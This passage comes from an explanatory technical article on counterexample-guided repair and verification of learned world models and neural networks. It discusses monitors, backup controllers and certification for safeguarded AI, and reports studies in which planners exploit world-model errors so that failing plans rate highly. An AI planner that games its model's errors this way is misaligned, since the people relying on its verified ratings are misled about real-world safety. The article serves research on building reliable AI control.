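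Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also derives a limit on the large ones. Suppose a policy earns between 0 and 1 point per step, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than one percentage point. Then, for effective planning horizons of up to 11 steps, if one policy scores more than one point higher than another in the model, it cannot score more than one point lower in the world. Making the error a hundred times smaller extends this guarantee to 101 steps, only about nine times as long. The error limit has to hold for every state and action, so a low average error on test data is not enough.

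### Covering everything the world can do

On a finite system, CEGAR is certain to end with a correct verdict because the model over-approximates the system, the check of each counterexample is exact, refinements are permanent, and only finitely many are possible. None of this is automatic for a learned world model, although careful design can secure some of it:

| Premise | Learned model in a repair loop | What could secure it |
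|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The model may omit real outcomes | Sets of outcomes wide enough to contain the real one |
| Exact check | The only exact test is to act in the world | Nothing fully, but monitors and backup controllers make tests less dangerous |
| Permanent removal | Retraining can undo a correction | Stored corrections that override the model |
| Finitely many errors | Continuous states allow infinitely many | Corrections that each cover a region of fixed size |

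Over-approximation determines whether the rounds are dangerous. With it, an approved plan cannot go wrong, and all remaining errors are false alarms.

A model can look correct without being an over-approximation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models that language models had written as code. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. The game models tended to contain unsupported structure, while most models of open-ended situations left out structure they should have contained. Neither tendency is over-approximation, since an invented rule can also exclude real outcomes. The paper points out that a correct planner cannot compensate for such errors, because they change the safety calculation.

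Over-approximation alone is easy. A model in which any action can lead to any state includes every real transition, but no plan can be verified in it. The hard part is excluding as many spurious transitions as possible while keeping every real one.

One approach is to have the model predict a set of possible outcomes where precise predictions are unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour. The model would specify a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this for systems that detect objects with sensors. The method divides the system's states into bins and gives each bin a range of detection probabilities. The verifier then calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system is safe, which hold if the ranges are right.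 To make it likely that all the ranges are right, the method divides the permitted risk of error among the bins. With 100 bins and a total risk of 5%, each range can have at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong.

If designers cannot cover everything, they can try to limit how often the model is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the probability of an error is at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. But ε has to bound the error probability in the situations the plan leads to. A model that is wrong in 0.1% of randomly chosen situations may be wrong far more often along a plan the planner picked for its high rating.

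### Testing a plan on the world

CEGAR checks a counterexample by a calculation on the concrete system, but the only exact test of a real-world plan is to carry it out. A simulator can catch some errors beforehand, but it is another world model with errors of its own.

A trial is also only one run, whereas CEGAR checks all the matching runs together. If a plan fails in 1% of attempts, one trial has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If a trial does fail, the failure may be an accident.

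Choosing between plans weakens the test further. Suppose a company tests 100 plans that are all unsafe, and each test has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe plan. The probability that at least one plan passes is 63%, and the company will use a plan that passed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) therefore distinguishes between certifying a selected plan with fresh data after the selection and certifying it with a guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once.

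A monitor can sometimes detect an error before the error causes harm. For example, the robot might slide five centimetres further than predicted on a harmless bend, well before it reaches the stairwell. *When World Models Lie* uses such differences between prediction and observation to estimate the model's current error, and adjusts the safety estimate to be less overconfident.

Dalrymple's plan for ARIA has a stricter arrangement, in which a verifier has to certify before each action that a backup controller will very probably still be able to bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't do this in time, the backup controller takes over from the current state, which the previous certificate already covers. A wrong prediction about the main task then leads to an interruption instead of an accident. The certificates still depend on a model of what a single action can do and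 how the backup controller performs. This model is smaller than one of the whole task, but it has to be sound.

### Keeping corrections permanent

When CEGAR splits an abstract state, the split is permanent, and the system being verified does not change. Corrections to a table can be just as permanent, because changing one entry does not affect the others. In a neural network, the same parameters influence many predictions, so retraining after one failure can bring back an older error. Designers can avoid this by storing corrections separately and having them override the network. Version control also helps preserve corrections, as long as nobody reverts them.

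The world can also change. If the warehouse gets a new floor, measurements from the old one no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume such changes will happen, partly because using powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations. Unless the model allows for a change in advance, the count of possible errors starts again.

### Counting the possible errors

Suppose a world model is a table that lists the next state for each combination of 100 states and four actions. Each action always has the same outcome in a given state, and the agent can see which state it is in. If an approved plan goes wrong, at least one entry on its path must be wrong. The engineers replace the first such entry with the state that actually followed. The table has 400 entries, so they can make at most 400 permanent corrections.

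If an action can have several outcomes, one observation does not fully determine an entry. Suppose each correction adds only the outcome just observed. Every entry starts with one outcome and may lack up to 99 others, so the limit rises to 39,600 corrections.

With continuous variables, the limit on the number of exploits depends on how much each patch covers. Suppose six variables, each between 0 and 1, describe the state and the action together, and a patch fixes every error within 0.1 of the point where a plan failed. As in the earlier cube example, distance means the largest difference in any one variable. The cube of possible values can be divided into a million smaller cubes with sides of 0.1. Any two points in the same small cube are within 0.1 of each other, so a patch at one fixes the other, and each small cube can produce at most one exploit. There can therefore be at most a million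 exploits, and working through that many at one a day would take more than 2,700 years.

| Reach of each patch | Most exploits, 2 variables | Most exploits, 6 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 64 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| Single points only | No limit | No limit |

If patches fix only single points, the planner can go on finding exploits practically forever. Suppose the model is wrong wherever the first variable is between 0.3 and 0.4. After a failure at 0.35, the planner can try 0.351, then 0.3501, then 0.35001 and so on. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the number of possible exploits is limited, but for six 32-bit numbers the limit exceeds 10^54.

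A patch can cover a whole region if the designers know that outcomes change only gradually, because they can then use one observation to bound the outcomes nearby. Errors below a certain size stop mattering, as with the safety margin for hybrid systems. Designers can also forbid everything within 0.1 of the failure without knowing what happens nearby, but this may rule out many plans that would have worked.

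The designers can go further and forbid everything untested. In the table, this means marking each of the 400 entries as dangerous until there is evidence about it. The planner then has no exploits to find, though it may be unable to reach its goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites MOReL (2020), which similarly treats very uncertain transitions in a learned model as dead ends. This protects against errors only where the uncertainty estimate is good, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations.

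### Learning without waiting for accidents

A planner that avoids everything untested needs a safe way to collect new data. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, provide one for systems such as drones and racing cars. Instead of a single model, their method keeps a set of all the models that are consistent with the data, within statistical error bounds. Slightly simplified, it repeats these steps:

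1. Find plans that are safe under every model in the set and end in a region known to be safe.
2. Among these, choose one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models.
3. Carry out the plan and measure what happens.
4. Remove the models that no longer fit.

The system either reaches the informative state as predicted or deviates in a way that shows which models to remove, so the measurements are useful in both cases.

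Prajapat and colleagues prove that this process learns the system's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, as far as noise allows, and that the system stays safe throughout with high probability. The set of models serves as the over-approximation. A removed model never returns, because the models in each new set must satisfy all the earlier bounds as well as the latest one. The tolerance keeps the number of rounds finite, since errors below it need no correction.

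This makes the errors harmless again. A drone flies cautiously and takes detours while the set is large, and it flies more directly as the set shrinks. If learning stalled, the drone would remain slow but safe.

The guarantee requires a region that is safe from the start and a known limit on how irregular the real dynamics can be. If this limit is too low, the set of models may exclude the true dynamics, and a plan that is safe under every model in the set can still fail. Any repair method can succeed only if the class of models it considers includes a correct one. The method also never discovers some safe policies, because the system could learn about them only by trying policies that might be unsafe.

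### When the planner finds nothing more

A repair loop can stop producing failures long before the model is correct. Suppose the first plan made from the 400-entry table has 12 steps and works as predicted, so the loop stops with at least 388 entries untested. A new destination may take the agent through some of those entries.

A "safe" verdict from CEGAR depends on an exhaustive search and an over-approximating model. "The planner found nothing more" proves safety only under the same two conditions:

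| | The model covers all real behaviour | The model may omit real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search finds no violation | Safe in the world | Safe in the model only |
| Partial search finds no violation | No proof | No proof |

Many planners only sample the possible plans. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that generates candidate plans at random and searches for the best. It keeps the candidates close to what the robot's original policy would do, because implausible actions take the world model outside its training data. The paper reports that this reduces exploits but does not eliminate them. The errors remain in the model, and the planner encounters them less often. Sampling can also miss dangers that the model represents. If one candidate in a million reveals a violation, a search of 1,000 candidates misses it 99.9% of the time.

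A partial search can still support a weaker claim if it comes with a reliable limit on what it may have missed. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 partly on this basis. A verifier at level 6 would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, it can also calculate how much it has covered, and at level 9 it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. They consider at least level 8 necessary for strong guarantees.

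The same distinction applies when engineers repair the AI system's policy instead of the world model. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that if a verifier searches for the counterexamples and the repair loop terminates, the resulting policy is guaranteed to be safe. This guarantee is again relative to the verifier's model.

An exhaustive search of a model cannot reveal what the model leaves out. The warehouse model was trained on data from dry days, so it contains no run in which a fast turn ends on the stairs. A verifier can check every run and correctly report that none is unsafe. To find the danger, the engineers need evidence from a wet floor, or a model that allowed for wet floors from the start.

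## What is known about repair loops for learned models

Most theorems about repair loops concern learned components that a verifier can check against an exact written requirement. The search for failures is then a calculation, as in CEGAR. This case is easier than repairing a world model, which no verifier can check against the world itself. Even in the easier case, it is not known whether the loop always terminates for ordinary neural networks.

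### Repairing a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and training adjusts the numerical parameters that determine what the neurons compute. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a loop in which a counterexample is an input that makes the network violate its requirement:

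1. Among the parameters that meet the requirement on every counterexample found so far, choose those that perform best.
2. Search all permitted inputs for the one that violates the requirement most.
3. If there is no violation, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

They treat repair as robust optimization, which looks for the best choice that satisfies a constraint in every possible circumstance. Each permitted input gives one constraint, so there are usually infinitely many, but step 1 uses only the finitely many on the list. If the loop ends, its parameters are the best possible, because they were the best under fewer constraints and also satisfy all the others. A corrected input stays corrected, provided that step 1 enforces the requirement on the whole list.

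Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the permitted inputs and the search:

| Model | Permitted inputs | Search returns | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in its input | Bounded polyhedron | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single neuron of a common type | Box | Worst violation, at a corner if possible | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
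| Linear in its input | Bounded | Any violation | No |

In the first two cases, the requirement must also be linear. A linear function on a polyhedron takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst violation is always at a corner. Once a corner is on the list, the model meets the requirement there and the search cannot return it again. A box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners, so the loop finds at most 1,024 counterexamples. The output of a single neuron never switches between rising and falling as one input increases, so its worst violation is also at a corner. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the box and can move whenever the parameters change, so the possible counterexamples cannot be limited to a finite list.

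The proof of non-termination uses a network with one parameter, θ, and one input, x, which can be any real number. The requirement is that max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) is at least 1, and performance is best when max(0, −θ) is smallest. Setting θ = −1 meets the requirement for every x, because the second term is then 1. But any θ of zero or more performs better, so the loop can start at θ = 1. The input x = 1 then violates the requirement, and θ = 2 fixes this. Then x = 2 is a violation, θ = 3 fixes it, and so on forever. Each round removes a counterexample for good but moves θ further from −1. Boetius and colleagues also construct a standard layered network on which the loop never ends, although there the loop may adjust only one of the parameters.

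A repair loop that accepts any violation, rather than finding the worst one, can fail to terminate even when the inputs are bounded. Suppose the goal is the smallest θ for which θ − x is at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the worst violation is x = 1, and correcting it gives the answer, θ = 1, in one step. A search that stops at the first violation it finds might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. θ takes each of these values in turn, so it approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1.

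A margin would stop this loop. If each repair has to make θ at least 0.01 larger than every x on the list, each new violation is more than 0.01 above the last, and at most 100 of them fit between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for a neural network with bounded inputs if there is a fixed limit on how steeply its output can change. Each correction then covers a region of fixed size, like the larger patches for world models. The repair tool that Boetius and colleagues used requires a margin of 0.0001, but retraining can make a network steeper, so the margin alone does not guarantee that the loop will stop.

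### How repair went in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested both kinds of search on four sets of networks. The first set came from ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. These networks must never give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow. In the second set, a network that reads handwritten digits had to give the right answer for 25 chosen images even after small changes to their pixels. The time limit was three hours for these two sets and one hour for the others.

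| Networks | Cases | Repaired using the worst violation | Repaired using the first violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 34 | 82% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database lookup | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% |

The search that can make the loop run forever did at least as well on every set. Finding the worst violation often saved rounds, but on the two larger kinds of network it usually took so long that the whole repair was slower. No failed repair took an unusually high number of rounds. Repairs failed either because they timed out or because step 1 could not fix all the listed counterexamples at once, so retraining was a bigger obstacle than divergence. The repairs did little damage elsewhere, and the typical aircraft network gave the same advice as before on more than 99% of test inputs.

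For linear models, the theory suggests a way to avoid the loop. If only the corners matter, a tool can impose the requirement at all of them from the start and solve the problem once. Boetius and colleagues tried this on 100 linear models that predict where an entry is stored in a database, with a permitted error of 100 places. The direct method repaired 72%. Two existing repair loops repaired 58% and 30%, though they were limited to two and five rounds. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small numerical margin, so the other 28% could not have been repaired even with more rounds.

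### Cutting down a convex set of candidates

The guarantees are much stronger when the remaining candidates form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two candidates contains only candidates. The one-parameter network lacks this property. Once x = 1 is on its list, θ must be −1 or less, or 2 or more, and the loop can search the wrong range forever.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, use convexity to design controllers. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If the number falls along every run, the system settles at the target. A control Lyapunov function only requires that, in each state, some control input makes the number fall. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan fix the terms of the function, such as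 x² and xy, and search for the coefficients:

1. The learner picks coefficients from the remaining candidates.
2. The verifier looks for a state in which the function is not positive or no control input makes it fall. If there is none, the search has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, an existing controller, the demonstrator, supplies a control input for that state. The learner discards every candidate that is not positive there or does not fall under this input.

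Both conditions in step 3 are linear in the coefficients, so each counterexample cuts the set of candidates along a flat boundary and leaves it convex.

A system without control inputs can illustrate one cut. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −y. The candidates are the functions ax² + by² with a and b between 0 and 1, and each changes at the rate −2ax² + 8axy − 2by². The learner starts in the middle of the square, with a = b = 0.5. At x = y = 1 this function changes at the rate −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so it rises there and the candidate fails. A function falls at this state only if b > 3a. That condition removes five sixths of the square and leaves a triangle. The second candidate is the triangle's centre of gravity, a = 1/9, b = 2/3. It is valid because every function with a > 0 and b > 4a falls everywhere except at the target.

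The choice of candidate matters as much as the counterexample. If the learner had started at a = 1, b = 0.01, the verifier could have returned the state x = 0.003, y = 1, which removes only 0.6% of the square. A cut at the centre of gravity removes at least 36% of any convex set, whichever counterexample the verifier returns. The centre of gravity takes a lot of computation to find, so Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. Each cut then shrinks the volume of the largest ellipsoid by at least a ninth.

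The set can keep shrinking without ever becoming empty, so the loop needs a margin δ to guarantee that it ends. It stops searching once the largest ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ, so it may miss functions that stop working when their coefficients change by less than δ. With r coefficients between −Δ and Δ, there are at most about r × ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8) rounds. One example, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, needs ten coefficients. If they lie between −2 and 2 and δ is 0.001, the limit is about 650 rounds. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises the limit only to about 1,230, whereas a smaller margin multiplied the bound for the grid of cells in hybrid systems.

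If the loop ends without finding a function, this shows only that no function with the chosen terms works robustly with the demonstrator's inputs. A poor demonstrator can make the search fail, but it cannot cause the loop to accept a wrong function, because the verifier checks every candidate against the system's equations. This guarantee holds only if those equations are known and correct, and the designers of a world model do not have such equations.

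The bound also becomes much worse without convexity. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, look for functions that are the maximum of several linear pieces. When a candidate fails in some state, the learner can either change the piece that is largest there or make another piece larger. Each option leaves a convex set of candidates, but the union of these sets need not be convex, so the algorithm explores each set as a separate branch of a tree. The basic version may never terminate. A second version abandons a branch when no ball of radius ε fits inside its set, which limits the depth of the tree. For four pieces, two variables and ε = 0.01, the depth is at most 275, but the bound on the number of branches exceeds 10^160.

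The problem is NP-hard even with two pieces, so a much better worst-case bound is unlikely. In practice, Berger and Sankaranarayanan found a function with eight pieces in about a minute, using a centre that is easier to compute but has a weaker guarantee. Their follow-up paper, *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (2022), removes the preset limit on the number of pieces. If that method fails, no such function exists within robustness limits the user sets.

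### Verifying a network that stays fixed

CEGAR can also verify a trained network without changing it, in which case termination is easy to prove. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's, so any upper limit that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original.

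Suppose a network takes inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and outputs 3 × max(0, x − 2y) + 5 × max(0, 4x − y). Merging the two neurons takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adds the outgoing weights, which gives 8 × max(0, 4x − y). At x = 1, y = 0, the merged network outputs 32 and the original outputs 23. If the output must not exceed 30, the merged network's violation is a false alarm, and splitting the merged neuron removes it.

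Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same way, so the method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies, each of which affects the output in only one way. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Copying can increase the number of hidden neurons to 1,200, and merging then leaves at most four per layer. Each refinement splits a merged neuron, so after at most about 1,200 splits the merged network computes exactly what the original does, and any counterexample found for it also holds for the original. The loop therefore ends as long as the underlying verifier finishes on each network.

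The bound is far smaller than the number of possible inputs, but to be useful, verification has to finish before refinement returns the network to full size. Among the runs that finished within 20 hours, the final network averaged 269 neurons, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. This reduction is only 13%, but it still helps because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with network size. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same termination argument to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, assuming that enough refinements restore the original. The method in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) ran 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier CEGAR tool for neural networks.

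### Planners that exploit learned world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner ends up with an exploit. Their world models predict numerical features of a camera's future view rather than full images. The main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 the model rates best, samples new ones around them and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration.

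In a task called Wall, the planner has to get through a door between two rooms. Its success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's rating of the plans kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share ranged from 0% to 68%.

Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting failing plans from the model's own predictions, and the best were only somewhat better than guessing. A repair loop for such a model therefore has to find failures by carrying out plans, which is safe only in a simulator.

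### Retraining on the failures

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of repair in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction most improves the predicted result. They ran its plans in a simulator, recorded what happened and trained the world model further on the recordings. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that retrains a policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to, with an expert supplying the right actions.

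Agrawal and colleagues also tried a second method that needs no simulator. It makes small changes to the states and actions in the original training data, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway. These are the success rates:

| Task | Plans run for retraining | Original model | Retrained on the planner's runs | Trained on altered data |
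|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 6,000 | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Moving a ball through a maze | 500 | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Getting through a door (Wall) | 1,920 | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Retraining on the planner's runs helped in only one of the three tasks. Even in that task, the gap between predicted and real results did not shrink, so the planner was still finding errors to exploit. Each rate comes from 50 test problems, so small differences could be chance, but thousands of extra runs should have had a clear effect if missing data were the main problem. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make this kind of planner reliable. They attribute the problem to the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in the actions, which can make a plan look much better or worse. Training on altered data reduces this sensitivity.

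The second method also trains the model to predict each recorded outcome for nearby states and actions. This assumes that small changes to a state or action hardly affect the outcome, and success fell sharply when the changes to the states were too large.

The experiment gives little evidence about how a longer loop would behave. The model passed through the new recordings only once, and an overall success rate does not show whether a corrected error later came back. Keeping the recordings in the training data makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because ordinary training reduces the average error. The loop that Boetius and colleagues analyse must instead satisfy the requirement at every listed counterexample.

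The results also depend on the planner and the task. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between prediction and reality in the maze when they used the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues likewise found that this planner lost none of the maze problems it had solved, but it lost half of those it had solved on Wall with the same type of world model. So a planner that seems robust on one task can exploit the model on another.

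On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the exploits to some position labels in the training data that did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached a success rate of 82%, compared with 39% for the standard planner on the original model. Correcting the labels removed a cause shared by many exploits, so the team did not need to find and patch them one by one.

They also improved the planner without retraining the world model. A small second network estimates which actions would have led from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match the estimate. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time in any of the tests. The errors remain in the world model, however, and a plan that exploits both networks at once can still avoid the penalty.
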